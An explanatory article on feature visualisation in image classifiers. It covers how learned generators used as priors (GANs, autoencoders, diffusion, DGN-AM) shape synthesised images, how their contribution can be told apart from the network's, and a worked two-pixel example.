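# Generative priors in feature visualisation: making images with a learned generator, and telling the network's contribution from the generator's

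## What feature visualisation is and why it needs a prior

Feature visualisation is a family of methods for finding out what a part of a trained neural network responds to. A program synthesises an image that makes the chosen part respond as strongly as possible, and a person looks at the image. The neuroscientists Hubel and Wiesel did something similar in the 1950s. They showed pictures to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. With an artificial network, the experimenter can use calculus to work out how to change a picture to increase the response, instead of guessing which pictures to try.

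Feature visualisation produces noise unless researchers build in a prior, an assumption about what images look like. The most realistic results come from using a second network as the prior, a generator that has learned to produce images. The generator makes the results readable but also influences what they show, so a convincing detail may come from the generator and carry no information about the network under study.

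### The search for an image

An image enters the network as an array of pixel values, x. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations. The search maximises the activation of a target called the unit. A unit can be a single neuron at one position, a channel (one detector applied at every position in the image), the output for a class such as "bell pepper", or a direction in activation space, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) mostly visualises channels.

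Write a(x) for the unit's activation. Activation maximisation is the search for an x that makes a(x) as large as possible. The standard procedure, as Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, set it out, is gradient ascent:

x(t+1) = x(t) + ε · ∂a(x(t))/∂x(t)

The search starts from an image of random noise, x(0). The program runs the image through the network and records the activation. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, then computes, for each pixel, how much the activation would rise if that pixel's value increased slightly. The program multiplies these numbers by a small step size, ε, adds them to the image, and repeats the process until the activation passes a threshold or the program reaches its step limit. Unlike in training, the weights stay fixed and only the image changes.

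To visualise a class output, one can maximise either the logit, which is the classifier's raw score for that class, or the probability, which a function called softmax computes from the logits of all the classes. Suppressing the evidence for other classes also raises the probability, and Olah and colleagues got better-looking images from logits. However, an image that maximises the "hartebeest" logit will probably raise the "impala" logit as well, because the two antelopes look alike, so the image may not show what is peculiar to the hartebeest unit.

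A maximum is also not a typical case. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, ran the search on a model that predicts human brain activity. For a face-selective region, their optimised images produced a predicted response about four times as large as the response to an ordinary photograph of a face.

### Why the unconstrained search gives noise

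CaffeNet is an early image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Starting from noise and maximising CaffeNet's score for "bell pepper" gives a picture that it classifies as a bell pepper but that looks to a person like coloured static. The picture is full of high frequencies, meaning that its values change sharply from one pixel to the next. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) reports such images that reached 99.99% confidence for the target class but were still mostly unrecognisable.

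Their leading hypothesis is that a classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of a label given an image, but not p(x), the probability of the image itself. The region of pixel space that it assigns to a class can therefore be vastly larger than the region the training photographs occupy, and nothing keeps a search that only maximises the class score near those photographs.

The gradient adds high-frequency noise, partly because many networks shrink the image as they process it, either by moving a filter two pixels at a time or by keeping only the largest value in each small block (max-pooling). *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives a small example in which a 2 × 2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 moves across a uniform 16 × 16 image two pixels at a time. The filter's positions never overlap, so each pixel is multiplied by exactly one weight, and that weight is the gradient of the summed outputs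 with respect to the pixel. In every block, three pixels receive a gradient of +1 and the fourth receives −1, so one step of gradient ascent adds a regular grid to the blank image. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured the effect in ResNet-50, a widely used classifier. High-frequency power in the gradient jumped at each max-pooling operation, even in an untrained copy, so some of the noise comes from the architecture rather than from anything the network has learned.

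That cannot be the whole explanation, because Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune also found fooling images with an evolutionary algorithm, which mutates pictures at random and uses no gradient. For pictures built pixel by pixel, the network's median confidence was only about 22% after 20,000 generations, but it still reached 99% for 45 ImageNet classes.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose a more recent explanation, based on the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so the directions standing for different features overlap. Small changes to hundreds of overlapping features can then add up to a large change in one target feature. A pattern that makes these changes would look like noise because the other features are unrelated to the target. In small artificial models, changing the amount of overlap changed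 how easily the model was fooled, and the reverse was also true. In a real network they could test only one of these two effects, and they acknowledge that the field has no consensus on the mechanism.

The static that gradient ascent produces from random noise is closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but a network classifies them as something else. The same gradient ascent, started from a photograph of a school bus, gives an image that still looks like a school bus but that the network labels "ostrich".

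The best evidence for the connection comes from networks trained to resist such attacks. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) ran the plain search, with no prior, on a standard ResNet-50 and on one trained against adversarial changes. The standard network gave meaningless patterns, while the robust one gave recognisable features that also appeared in the test photographs that most strongly activated each unit. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) suggests that this happens because robust training makes a network drop features that predict the label but do not survive small changes to the image. In a synthetic dataset where the fragile features were known in advance, the network dropped exactly those features.

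So an ordinary network really does respond to the static. Suppressing the static to learn how the network handles photographs means losing information about how the network behaves on other inputs.

### From weak priors to strong ones

A prior is whatever makes the search favour some images over others, regardless of what the unit responds to. The simplest way to add one is to subtract a penalty, so that the search maximises

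a(x) − λR(x)

where R(x) is large for images that look wrong and λ sets how much that counts. Olah and colleagues arrange the options along a range from weak to strong, with the unregularised search at one end and real photographs at the other.

Penalties on high frequencies are relatively weak priors. R may be the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, or the program may blur the image slightly at each step. Both methods remove static, but they also discourage sharp edges, which belong in most pictures.

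Random transformation shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that excite the unit under all these changes can build up. Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and rescaled it by up to 5%, over 2,560 steps. They also optimised the image's frequency components instead of its pixels, which slows the growth of high frequencies without preventing it.

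*SALVE* (2025) still uses these weak priors, combining total variation, a penalty on large pixel values and random transformations to visualise the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. But weak priors constrain only local texture. The CaffeNet bell pepper becomes several shiny green fragments scattered over the picture, and it is hard to tell whether the network never learned the shape of a whole pepper or whether adding more skin was easier for the search. Deeper networks are also harder to visualise. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the method of Olah and colleagues fails on modern architectures however many transformations one applies, and that the results contain far more high-frequency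 energy than natural images do. The paper proposes a new weak prior, though many other researchers had already turned to learned priors.

A learned prior replaces the hand-written penalty with a model trained on real images. The model gives the visualisations global structure and natural colour, but it also adds whatever regularities its training images had, including ones that the network under study does not respond to.

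The most restrictive approach is to search only a dataset and select the photographs that excite the unit most. These photographs are realistic, but they often contain things that merely happen to appear together. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a neuron that fires for a picture of a lawn mower on grass. We can't tell from the photograph whether the neuron responds to the mower or to the grass. The dataset may also lack the most informative images.

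A weak prior therefore adds few misleading correlations, but the images may be unreadable or far from anything the network processes in use. A strong prior makes the images readable, but their details may reflect correlations in the training photographs more than what the unit responds to.

### Learned generators

A generator is a trained network G that turns a list of numbers, the code h, into an image G(h). The space of all possible codes is its latent space, and the set of images it can produce is its range. The search adjusts the code rather than the pixels to maximise a(G(h)), with both networks frozen. In the 2016 work by Nguyen and colleagues, the code had 4,096 numbers and the images had more than 150,000 pixel values. Changing one number in the code altered many pixels in a coordinated way. The search cannot produce an image outside the range, however strongly the unit would respond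 to it.

Several kinds of network can serve as the learned generator. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), two networks train against each other. A generator makes images from codes, and a discriminator learns to tell those images from real photographs. The generator learns to make images that the discriminator classifies as real. After training, the generator makes images without the discriminator.

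An autoencoder has an encoder that compresses an image into a short code and a decoder that rebuilds the image from that code. The decoder can then serve as a generator. A variational autoencoder (VAE) also trains its codes to follow a simple known distribution, so that codes drawn at random from it give plausible images. A denoising autoencoder learns to remove noise added to its input. Its correction points towards more probable inputs, which helps bring a search back from improbable images.

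Diffusion models extend denoising to generating images. They start with pure noise and remove it in many small steps, at each step estimating the clean image and moving part of the way towards it. A text prompt often guides the process. To visualise a unit, Zhou, Luo and colleagues add a push at every step in the direction that raises the unit's activation (*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2026).

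### Two sources for one image

Researchers saw from the start that a learned prior can make it unclear what an image shows about the network. The 2016 paper that introduced the search through a GAN-trained generator has a section on whether the images show "what the neurons prefer or what the prior prefers". A year later Olah and colleagues wrote that learned priors give the most photorealistic results, but that viewers may be unable to tell the network's contribution from the prior's. A 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues lists this as an open problem. A powerful prior raises the risk of misleading images, because a visual feature might come from the prior, the network or both. Nguyen and colleagues had reason to be less worried, since they had found that their own generator could also draw blurred, cut-up and wrongly coloured pictures.

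Fel and colleagues go further and call the two contributions "impossible to disentangle". That seems right for a single finished image but too strong in general, because an experimenter can vary the network, the generator or the image and see what changes. Fel and colleagues also say that penalties and random transformations are faithful because they depend only on the model under study. Zhou and colleagues disagree, and their argument is stronger. A penalty favours some images over others, so the result always mixes what excites the unit with what the penalty allows. A total variation penalty, for instance, makes everything too smooth. Unlike over-smoothing, which looks like an artefact, a generator's contribution looks like content.

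This matters in practice to people who audit networks, because a test set can only reveal faults that its own images trigger, and synthesised images may reveal others. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 hidden faults in an image classifier, one of which made it label pictures containing a fork as cicadas. They then tested how well existing methods helped people find the triggers. The best of the seven synthesis methods they took from earlier work searched for images using a generator, so an auditor who refuses to use generators may miss faults. But Casper and colleagues warn that even when a person can interpret a synthetic feature, only further testing can show whether it affects the network through its visible content or through some hidden pattern.

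Nguyen and colleagues argued in 2016 that if an image synthesised for the lawn mower neuron contains grass, we can be more confident that the neuron has learned to attend to grass. That inference is weaker if the generator was trained on photographs, because it has presumably learned that lawn mowers stand on grass and may add the grass itself. An auditor could then report that the network uses grass as a shortcut when it does not. The auditor could also miss a real fault, because a natural-image prior can leave out evidence that matters to the network but does not look natural, as Zhou and colleagues concede of their own method. That evidence may be what triggers the fault.

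A case in the 2019 survey shows the safer practice of checking a generated result against a real photograph. The researchers used a generator to find images for which a captioning network would output "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches with no birds. The missing birds might have been the generator's fault, so the researchers erased the bird from a real photograph of one on a branch and ran the captioner on that, and it still reported a bird.

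Even an image made without a generator needs checking before an auditor relies on it. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, note that researchers have proposed feature visualisation as an auditing tool. They found that ordinary networks process these images and natural ones along largely different paths, so a strong response to a synthesised image is weak evidence about how the network reaches its answer for a photograph.

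## How the generator's contribution enters the image

Methods that search through a generator all solve some version of the same problem. The program looks for the code z that maximises

a(G(z)) − R(z)

and then shows the image G(z). (The letter z replaces the earlier h, because most of the literature writes codes that way.) As before, a is the unit's activation. R is again a penalty, but it now applies to the code instead of the image. Nguyen and colleagues write the search as repeated steps,

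z(t+1) = z(t) + ε₁ · ∂a(G(z(t)))/∂z(t) − ε₂ · ∂R(z(t))/∂z(t)

with one step size for the unit and another for the penalty.

The network under study affects the result only through *a*. The generator affects it in three ways. First, it limits which images are possible. Second, its derivatives filter the network's gradient as it passes from the pixels to the code. Third, the penalty *R*, which the experimenter chooses to suit the generator, favours some codes over others.

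### The range and the penalty

A search restricted to a generator's range can still produce unrealistic images, because a generator turns any code into an image, including codes unlike those used in training. A GAN's training codes usually come from a simple distribution centred on zero, and a search can move far outside it. *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024) describes this problem in a related task, where a program alters an image until a classifier's prediction changes. Plain gradient steps can take the code out of the region that the training data covered, so the generator has to extrapolate and the images become unrealistic. According to *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026), such searches can even end in adversarial examples, which people use a generator to avoid.

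The penalty keeps the search near codes similar to those the generator was trained on. A common choice is R(z) = λ‖z‖², a constant times the squared length of the code. Nguyen and colleagues used a small penalty of this kind and also clipped the code. Together, the penalty and clipping act as a rough Gaussian prior over codes.

However, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) point out in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* that a probable code does not always give a probable image. A generator can map a large region of codes to almost the same image, or a small region to many different ones. A search that prefers short codes may therefore miss the images that the generator produces most often.

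A penalty can also supply information about the class being visualised. Montavon and colleagues visualised the classes of a small network that recognises handwritten digits. In the version with a generator, they penalised distance from the average code for the chosen digit. The images were sharp and realistic, and the network classified them with full certainty. But the penalty pulled the search towards the right digit, so the clear shapes are weak evidence of what the network had learned.

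### The Jacobian as a filter

The generator's Jacobian, J, is a table with one row for each pixel value and one column for each number in the code. Each entry is the rate at which that pixel value changes as that number rises. Write g for the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels, which is what produced static in the unconstrained search. By the chain rule, the code receives

Jᵀg

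This adds up the pixel gradient over all the pixels that a number in the code controls, weighted by how strongly it controls them. A step of size ε along this gradient then changes the image by approximately

ε · JJᵀg

A search in pixel space would have changed it by εg, so the matrix JJᵀ is what the generator contributes to each step.

Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, derive this for privacy attacks that run the same kind of search on a face classifier to reconstruct the faces in its training data. They call backpropagation through the generator a "geometric filter" because it removes any part of g that matches no change the generator can make.

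Peng and colleagues also measured how much of the network's gradient, g, remains after this filtering. Their score is the cosine of the angle between g and its projection onto the changes the generator can make to the image. A random vector scores about √(k/d), where k is the number of values in the code and d the number in the image. That would be roughly 0.16 for the 2016 generator, which has 4,096 code values and just over 150,000 pixel values. In tests of ordinary classifiers with two GANs trained on faces, the real gradients scored only slightly higher than random vectors, so the filter discards most of the network's gradient. The score stayed low even as the classifier's confidence in the target class rose.

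Peng and colleagues treat the discarded part as noise. This assumption is reasonable for an attacker who wants images of faces, but riskier for someone studying the network, because ordinary networks respond to static.

JJᵀ also rescales the image changes it lets through, amplifying those that need only a small movement of the code and weakening those that need a large one. Wang and Ponce (2021), in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, measured how uneven this rescaling is in a range of pretrained GANs. They computed the eigenvalues of JᵀJ, which give the squared rate of image change along different directions in the code. They used a perceptual measure of image change, but plain pixel differences gave almost the same pattern.

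The eigenvalues spanned five to ten orders of magnitude. In BigGAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet, 10 of the 256 directions accounted for 99% of the total. In FC6, a generator of the kind that Nguyen and colleagues used in 2016, 297 of 4,096 did. BigGAN's strongest directions for varying an image within a class changed an object's size, its distance and the way its head faced, and weaker ones changed background and shading. Much of the unevenness comes from training, since the spectra became flatter when Wang and Ponce shuffled the generators' weights.

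They also ran activation maximisation on units in AlexNet, the classifier on which CaffeNet is based. They could cut the search in FC6 from 4,096 dimensions to 500 without lowering the highest activations. Most of the code's dimensions therefore make little difference to such a search.

*Diffeomorphic Optimization* (Winkler, Leaver Fay and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approach to design proteins, and proves a general result for generators that can also run backwards, from output to code. A small gradient step in the code is equivalent to a gradient step along the surface of realistic data, up to terms in the square of the step size, provided one measures distance on that surface by how far the code moves. Which changes count as small therefore depends on the generator.

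*Feature Visualization* explains that preconditioning, which changes how a search measures distance, alters the direction of steepest ascent and therefore which of many local maxima the search reaches, but does not move the maxima. The range and the penalty, by contrast, can change which image is best. In practice the Jacobian matters too, because a search has a limited number of steps and will barely move along a direction a million times weaker than another.

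### An example with two pixels

An image of two pixels is enough to show the effect exactly. Let 0 stand for mid-grey and positive values for brighter shades. Suppose that the prior is Gaussian, that each pixel has variance 1, and that the two have a correlation of 0.8, so they tend to be bright or dark together, as neighbouring pixels in photographs do. The covariance matrix Σ then has 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere. The unit is a weighted sum of the pixels, a = w·x, and the search maximises

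2a + log p(x) = 2w·x − ½xᵀΣ⁻¹x + constant

At the maximum the gradient is zero, so 2w = Σ⁻¹x, and the best image is

x = 2Σw

A unit with w = (1, 0), for example, responds to the first pixel and ignores the second. Its best image is (2, 1.6), but setting the second pixel to 0 leaves the activation at 2. The second pixel is bright only because (2, 1.6) is about 35 times as probable under the prior as (2, 0). Someone looking at the image would wrongly conclude that the unit responds to both pixels.

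The same prior can take the form of a generator. Let the code contain two independent numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the generator compute the pixels as

x₁ = z₁ and x₂ = 0.8z₁ + 0.6z₂

with the penalty R(z) = ½‖z‖². For this generator JJᵀ is exactly Σ. Starting from a grey image, where the penalty has no gradient, the first step already goes in the direction (1, 0.8). The filter alone has added the second pixel. Counting the activation more heavily doesn't help here: replacing the 2 in the objective with 20 makes the whole image ten times brighter and leaves the ratio between the pixels the same.

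A second unit, with w = (0, 1), responds only to the second pixel, and its best image is (1.6, 2). The two units respond to different pixels, yet their best images have a cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 would mean that the images differ at most in overall brightness.

In this case, anyone who knows the prior can undo its effect and recover the weights, because multiplying (2, 1.6) by the inverse of Σ gives (2, 0), which is 2w. The correction is sensitive to errors in the assumed prior, though. Assuming a correlation of 0.7 would give about (1.73, 0.39), which wrongly implies that the unit has a small positive weight on the second pixel. With a real generator, JJᵀ has no inverse, because it has a row and a column for every pixel value but a rank no higher than the length of the code.

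Suppose the generator's code is a single number z, and let G(z) = (z, z), so that both pixels always have the same value, with the penalty ½z². For either unit, the search maximises 2z − ½z², which gives z = 2 and the image (2, 2). The image depends only on the sum of the unit's two weights, which is 2 in both cases, so even someone who knew the generator completely couldn't tell from the image which unit it belongs to.

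*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) states the general principle in discussing images reconstructed from brain activity. Information about the target enters through the recorded data, and by the data-processing inequality, no later processing can add any. In feature visualisation, the recorded data are the unit's activations and gradients. A generator can make them easier to read or lose part of them, but the detail it adds provides no further information about the unit.

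The table gives the best images for these two units and for a third, with w = (1, −1), which responds to the difference between the pixels. The first column of images shows what the search would find if the prior treated the pixels as independent.

| Unit's weights | Independent pixels | Correlation of 0.8 | One-number code |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 1.6) | (2, 2) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (1.6, 2) | (2, 2) |
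| (1, −1) | (2, −2) | (0.4, −0.4) | (0, 0) |

### Added details, hidden preferences and flattened differences

A generator can mislead by adding details that often appear with what the unit responds to. Examples are the bright second pixel in the image for (1, 0), and grass under a lawn mower when the unit responds only to the mower. These details don't lower the activation, so the search can leave them in.

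The generator can also hide a unit's preferences. The unit with weights (1, −1) is a tiny edge detector, and the one-number generator cannot draw an edge. The gradient on the code is exactly zero, so the search never moves and the image is blank. An auditor might conclude that the unit responds to nothing. With the correlated prior, an edge does appear, but at a fifth of the contrast it has with independent pixels.

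A unit's preference can be missing from the image even when the generator could draw it. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two measurement channels. One channel picks up a brain signal mixed with a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and the other picks up only the disturbance. The best way to extract the signal is to subtract the second channel from the first, so the weights are (1, −1). If the signal and the disturbance are unrelated, multiplying these weights by the channels' covariance matrix gives a pattern with 0 for the second channel. If the channels were pixels, the best image would leave the second one grey, even though the unit gives it as much weight as the first and brightening it would lower the activation.

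The remaining error is that the generator can make different units look alike, as happened with (1, 0) and (0, 1). BigGAN's spectrum suggests how this could happen in a full-scale generator. If two units' gradients differ mainly outside BigGAN's few strong directions, the images will hardly show the difference. Similar images from a generator are therefore poor evidence that two units do similar things. Different images are better evidence that the units differ, provided that the generator, starting code and settings were the same, because only the unit can then have caused the difference.

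Researchers who reconstruct images from brain activity have encountered an extreme form of flattening. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct what people imagine, describes how the output, as it depends less on the brain data, collapses to the generator's typical picture for the category the system has inferred, while looking just as good.

Flattening is hard to notice because each image is convincing on its own. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024) traces the mistake of treating realism as a sign of accuracy to the older beliefs that realistic images are hard to produce from brain activity and that an accurate reconstruction would look realistic. The inference fails when a generator makes realistic images whatever the data contain. In Kamitani and Shirakawa's illustrative example, a viewer who thinks of a convincing output as one hit among a million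 possibilities, when the generator effectively has only 50, overrates the evidence by a factor of 20,000.

### Typical images and causes

People who use generators can reply that the added details are not errors. In use, a network receives natural images, not arbitrary arrays of pixels, so one can legitimately ask which natural images excite a unit. If lawn mowers nearly always stand on grass, a picture of a mower on grass answers that question correctly.

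The two-pixel example supports this reply. Among many images drawn from the prior, those that give the unit with weights (1, 0) an activation of 2 have a second pixel that averages 1.6. The image (2, 1.6) is therefore the average natural image at that activation. Montavon and colleagues reach a similar result for classifiers. If the objective is the log probability of the class plus log p(x), then by Bayes' rule the best image is the most probable input for that class, to the extent that the classifier and the prior are accurate.

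For brain recordings, Haufe and colleagues recommend multiplying a classifier's weights w by the data's covariance matrix Σ. The resulting pattern, Σw, describes how the signal appears in the data, while the weights describe what the classifier computes. A large weight may only mean that a channel helps cancel a disturbance, yet people had been reading the weights as a map of where in the brain a signal was. A surgeon who relied on such a map might cut in the wrong place. For a single linear unit, w and Σw are proportional in general only if the channels are uncorrelated and equally variable, which is not true of the pixels in photographs.

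The reply depends on the prior matching the images that the network will receive. A generator trained on ImageNet photographs can at best show which ImageNet-like photographs excite a unit, and one that produces only part of that variety shows less. If the prior is too strong, the search mostly maximises the prior. Montavon and colleagues say that, for learning what a correctly recognised class looks like, the main danger is a prior that is too weak, because the image may then be far from any real input. For checking a network for faults, they advise above all against a prior fitted too closely to a particular dataset, because it can hide the faults. They suggest that a mild preference for natural colours may be enough.

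Even with a perfectly matched prior, an image doesn't show whether changing one detail alone would change the activation. Only the first pixel affects the activation of the unit with weights (1, 0), but the image (2, 1.6) doesn't show this. *Feature Visualization* describes the ability to separate causes from things that merely accompany them as a main reason to synthesise images instead of searching a dataset, and a strong learned prior removes part of that advantage.

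The causal question matters most when features appear in unusual combinations, for example when a mower stands on a concrete floor, or when an auditor wants to know whether a classifier relies on the background. To answer it, the experimenter has to compare images that differ in one detail, such as (2, 1.6) and (2, 0). The search will not produce the second image, because the prior makes it improbable, so the experimenter has to make it by editing.

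## Searching the code of a GAN-trained generator

Nguyen and colleagues introduced this search in 2016 as deep generator network activation maximisation (DGN-AM). Its generator came from earlier work by two members of the team, Dosovitskiy and Brox. Their 2016 paper, *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, examined how much of a photograph can be rebuilt from the activations inside a classifier. The generator therefore learned to reconstruct photographs from the activations of one particular classifier, CaffeNet.

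### Training a generator to invert CaffeNet

Training involves four networks. The encoder is CaffeNet cut off at a chosen layer, and the activations of that layer for a photograph are the code. The generator turns the code back into an image. The comparator is CaffeNet up to the end of its convolutional layers, and it computes features of both the generated image and the original photograph. The fourth network is a discriminator, as in any GAN. The encoder and comparator stay fixed while the generator and discriminator are trained.

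The generator learns by minimising a weighted sum of three losses:

L = 0.01 · L_feat + 100 · L_adv + 0.000002 · L_img

L_img is the squared difference between the pixels of the generated image and those of the photograph. L_feat is the squared difference between their comparator features. L_adv is small when the discriminator takes the generated image for a real one. The weights don't show how much each loss matters, because L_img and L_feat add up errors over many positions in the image and L_adv does not.

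Dosovitskiy and Brox removed the losses in turn to see what each one did. With the pixel loss alone, the images were blurred, because the code does not record exactly where fine details are and the generator averaged the likely positions. Adding only the adversarial loss made the images sharp, but they no longer showed the objects in the photographs, because any natural-looking picture that roughly matched the blurred one could satisfy both losses. Pixel and feature losses without the adversarial loss gave noisy images, since many unnatural images have the same features as a natural one. Dropping the pixel loss changed the images little but made training harder to tune.

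Their error figures give an idea of how much the generator makes up. They trained one generator on codes from fc6, CaffeNet's first fully connected layer. The pixel distance between a photograph and its reconstruction was 55% of the average distance between two unrelated photographs. A generator trained with the pixel loss alone had a lower error, 46%, but its images were blurred. When they compared fc6 activations instead of pixels, the first generator had the lower error, 48% against 79%.

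A larger pixel error does not make a reconstruction worse. Dosovitskiy and Brox note in the first version of their paper that a plain grey image is closer in pixels to a pattern of zebra stripes than the same pattern shifted by one stripe. But the larger error does mean that the generator draws crisp stripes without exact information about their position. It also draws whatever the code leaves open the same way each time, because the training data contain only one photograph for each code and none of the losses rewards variety.

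In the basic form of DGN-AM, the network under study is also CaffeNet, so CaffeNet supplies the code, scores the reconstructions during training and contains the unit being visualised. This helps the method. Nguyen and colleagues got their best images this way, and quality fell as the network under study became less like CaffeNet. It also means that the generator has already been trained at length on the features CaffeNet responds to.

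### The search

Nguyen and colleagues look for the code y that maximises

Φh(G(y)) − λ‖y‖, with λ = 0.005

Here Φ is the network under study, h is the unit, and y is the code written as z in the previous section, so Φh(G(y)) is the same quantity as a(G(z)). The search runs as follows:

1. It starts from a random code of 4,096 numbers.
2. The generator draws the image for that code, and the network under study computes the unit's activation.
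3. Backpropagation carries the gradient through both frozen networks to the code.
4. The program moves the code a small step in the direction that raises the activation, and shrinks it slightly towards zero.
5. It clips each number to a range from 0 to three standard deviations, and goes back to step 2.

Clipping improved the images substantially. To set the range, the team ran ImageNet's validation photographs through the encoder and measured how much each number in the code varied. The lower limit is 0 because fc6 replaces negative activations with 0.

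Clipping limits each number in the code separately, so every number can lie in its usual range while the combination is one that no photograph would produce. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016), a follow-up to DGN-AM, notes that DGN-AM has no learned prior over codes. It describes the shrinking as multiplying the whole code by 1 − λ at each step, which corresponds to a penalty on the code's squared length.

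### Whole objects and repeated fragments

The layer that supplies the code has a large effect on the image. Nguyen and colleagues compared generators trained on two of CaffeNet's convolutional layers, conv3 and conv5, with generators trained on its fully connected layers, fc6 and fc7. Codes from the convolutional layers gave images full of repeated fragments, while codes from the fully connected layers gave coherent objects, with the best images coming from fc6.

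Generators reconstruct photographs much more accurately from the earlier layers, but a code computed from a photograph already contains a consistent scene, while activation maximisation has to build the code from nothing. Each number in a convolutional code describes a small patch of the image. The search adjusts these patches independently, with no constraint on whether the picture contains one robin or four. Each number in an fc6 code draws on the whole image, and together they can represent how many objects there are and their sizes and positions. The team also suggest that convolutional codes may be harder to search because they are longer, which fits the results too.

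Nguyen and colleagues conclude from the coherent images that even CaffeNet's output units capture an object's global structure, contrary to an earlier suggestion that classifiers learn only telltale colours and textures. Yet the same output units gave repeated fragments when the generator took conv3 or conv5 codes, so the choice of generator determined whether a whole object appeared. The coherent images do show that fc6 contains information about whole objects, because the fc6 code is the generator's only input. They are much weaker evidence that a particular output unit requires a whole object. The team's stronger argument comes from separate tests in which they trained networks on altered photographs.

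Comparisons that keep the generator fixed and vary the network are more informative. The team visualised CaffeNet's output units every 10,000 training steps. Early images for "swimming trunks" showed people against blue ocean, but by about 300,000 steps they had gradually changed to show the trunks themselves. The generator stayed the same, so the change must reflect something the classifier learned. The generator may still have embellished both pictures, for example by adding people the unit did not require.

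### Settings chosen by eye

DGN-AM has three main settings: the penalty weight λ, the number of steps and the step size. Nguyen and colleagues tried random combinations and kept the ones that gave the best-looking images, because the method is meant to produce images people can interpret. They also report no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognisable its image was. When they compared layers, they tuned the settings separately for each generator.

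All three settings affect how far the code moves from its starting point and from typical codes. Choosing them for image quality therefore means choosing whatever prior strength makes the images look natural. The final images look natural partly because of this choice, so their natural look can't be used as evidence that the network has learned natural-looking structure.

This is harder to correct because how recognisable an image is doesn't correlate with how strongly it excites the units. If it did, choosing recognisable images would at least select for higher activation. In the two-pixel example, (2, 1.6) and (2, 0) excite the unit equally, but someone who picks the more natural image gets the irrelevant bright pixel.

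The selection mainly affects conclusions about how complete, sharp or lifelike a unit's preferred image is. It cannot explain why the "candle" unit yields a candle and the "lipstick" unit a lipstick, because the settings apply to a generator as a whole. The team also published 120 randomly chosen images alongside their best ones. An experimenter who wants to draw conclusions about image quality could choose the settings on one group of units, fix them, and then show a random sample of images from other units together with their activations.

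### Memorisation, variety and animal faces

A powerful generator might reproduce photographs from its training set. To check for this, Nguyen and colleagues looked for the training photograph of the same class that was closest to each synthetic image. They measured closeness in pixels and in the activations of each of CaffeNet's eight layers, because activations are better than pixels for finding a picture with the same content in a different position. They found no sign of copying.

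Some of their other images are also unlikely to be copies. When they maximised two units at once, with an extra penalty to stop one from dominating, the search produced a brambling (a small finch) with a gazelle's horns, and a brambling printed on an apron. But a generator can avoid copying and still reproduce combinations of objects that are common in photographs. Maximising "American lobster" and "candles" gave people eating a lobster from a plate. The team thought such results revealed a new aspect of what a unit has learned. The people could equally come from the generator, which was trained on many photographs of meals, and the memorisation check can't distinguish between these explanations.

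The images for a single unit also vary little. In the follow-up paper, Nguyen and colleagues call this a major limitation of DGN-AM. For the class "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, nearly all the images show a close-up of one plant against a green background, with slight differences in the angle and number of flowers. Searches from different random codes often end in the same place. Real photographs of cardoons are much more varied, though the nine that excite the unit most look very similar to the synthetic ones.

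That resemblance suggests DGN-AM finds the kind of image that excites the unit most. It also means the images leave out most of what the unit responds to. Agreement between several runs is weak confirmation because the runs share a generator and a penalty and add no random noise during the search. Activation maximisation with other priors has the same tendency, so the generator is not the only cause.

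Not every class produced a complete object, and the images for some dog breeds were patches of fur. Nguyen and colleagues looked at how many training photographs in a class showed a typical, complete view. The share was 49% for bramblings and 39% for beacons, whose synthetic images usually showed the whole object, but 2% for school buses and 3% for tabby cats, whose images did not. The share did not fully predict the result, since joysticks, at 19%, came out well and cups, at 18%, did not. Because the classifier and the generator both learned from ImageNet, these percentages alone don't show whether the pattern reached the images through the classifier or the generator.

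Faces are a clearer case of a fault in the generator. The team compared DGN-AM with an older method that uses a total variation penalty and starts from an average of real images. For units throughout CaffeNet, the two methods' images often suggested that a unit detects the same thing, and DGN-AM's had more realistic colours and textures. But DGN-AM rendered the faces of people and other animals badly, so a person who saw only its images could overlook a face detector that is recognisable in images made with the weaker prior. One possible reason is that the discriminator, which Dosovitskiy and Brox designed to assess local statistics, averages what it detects over the whole image and so may do little to penalise an eye in the wrong place.

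### A linear map in place of the search

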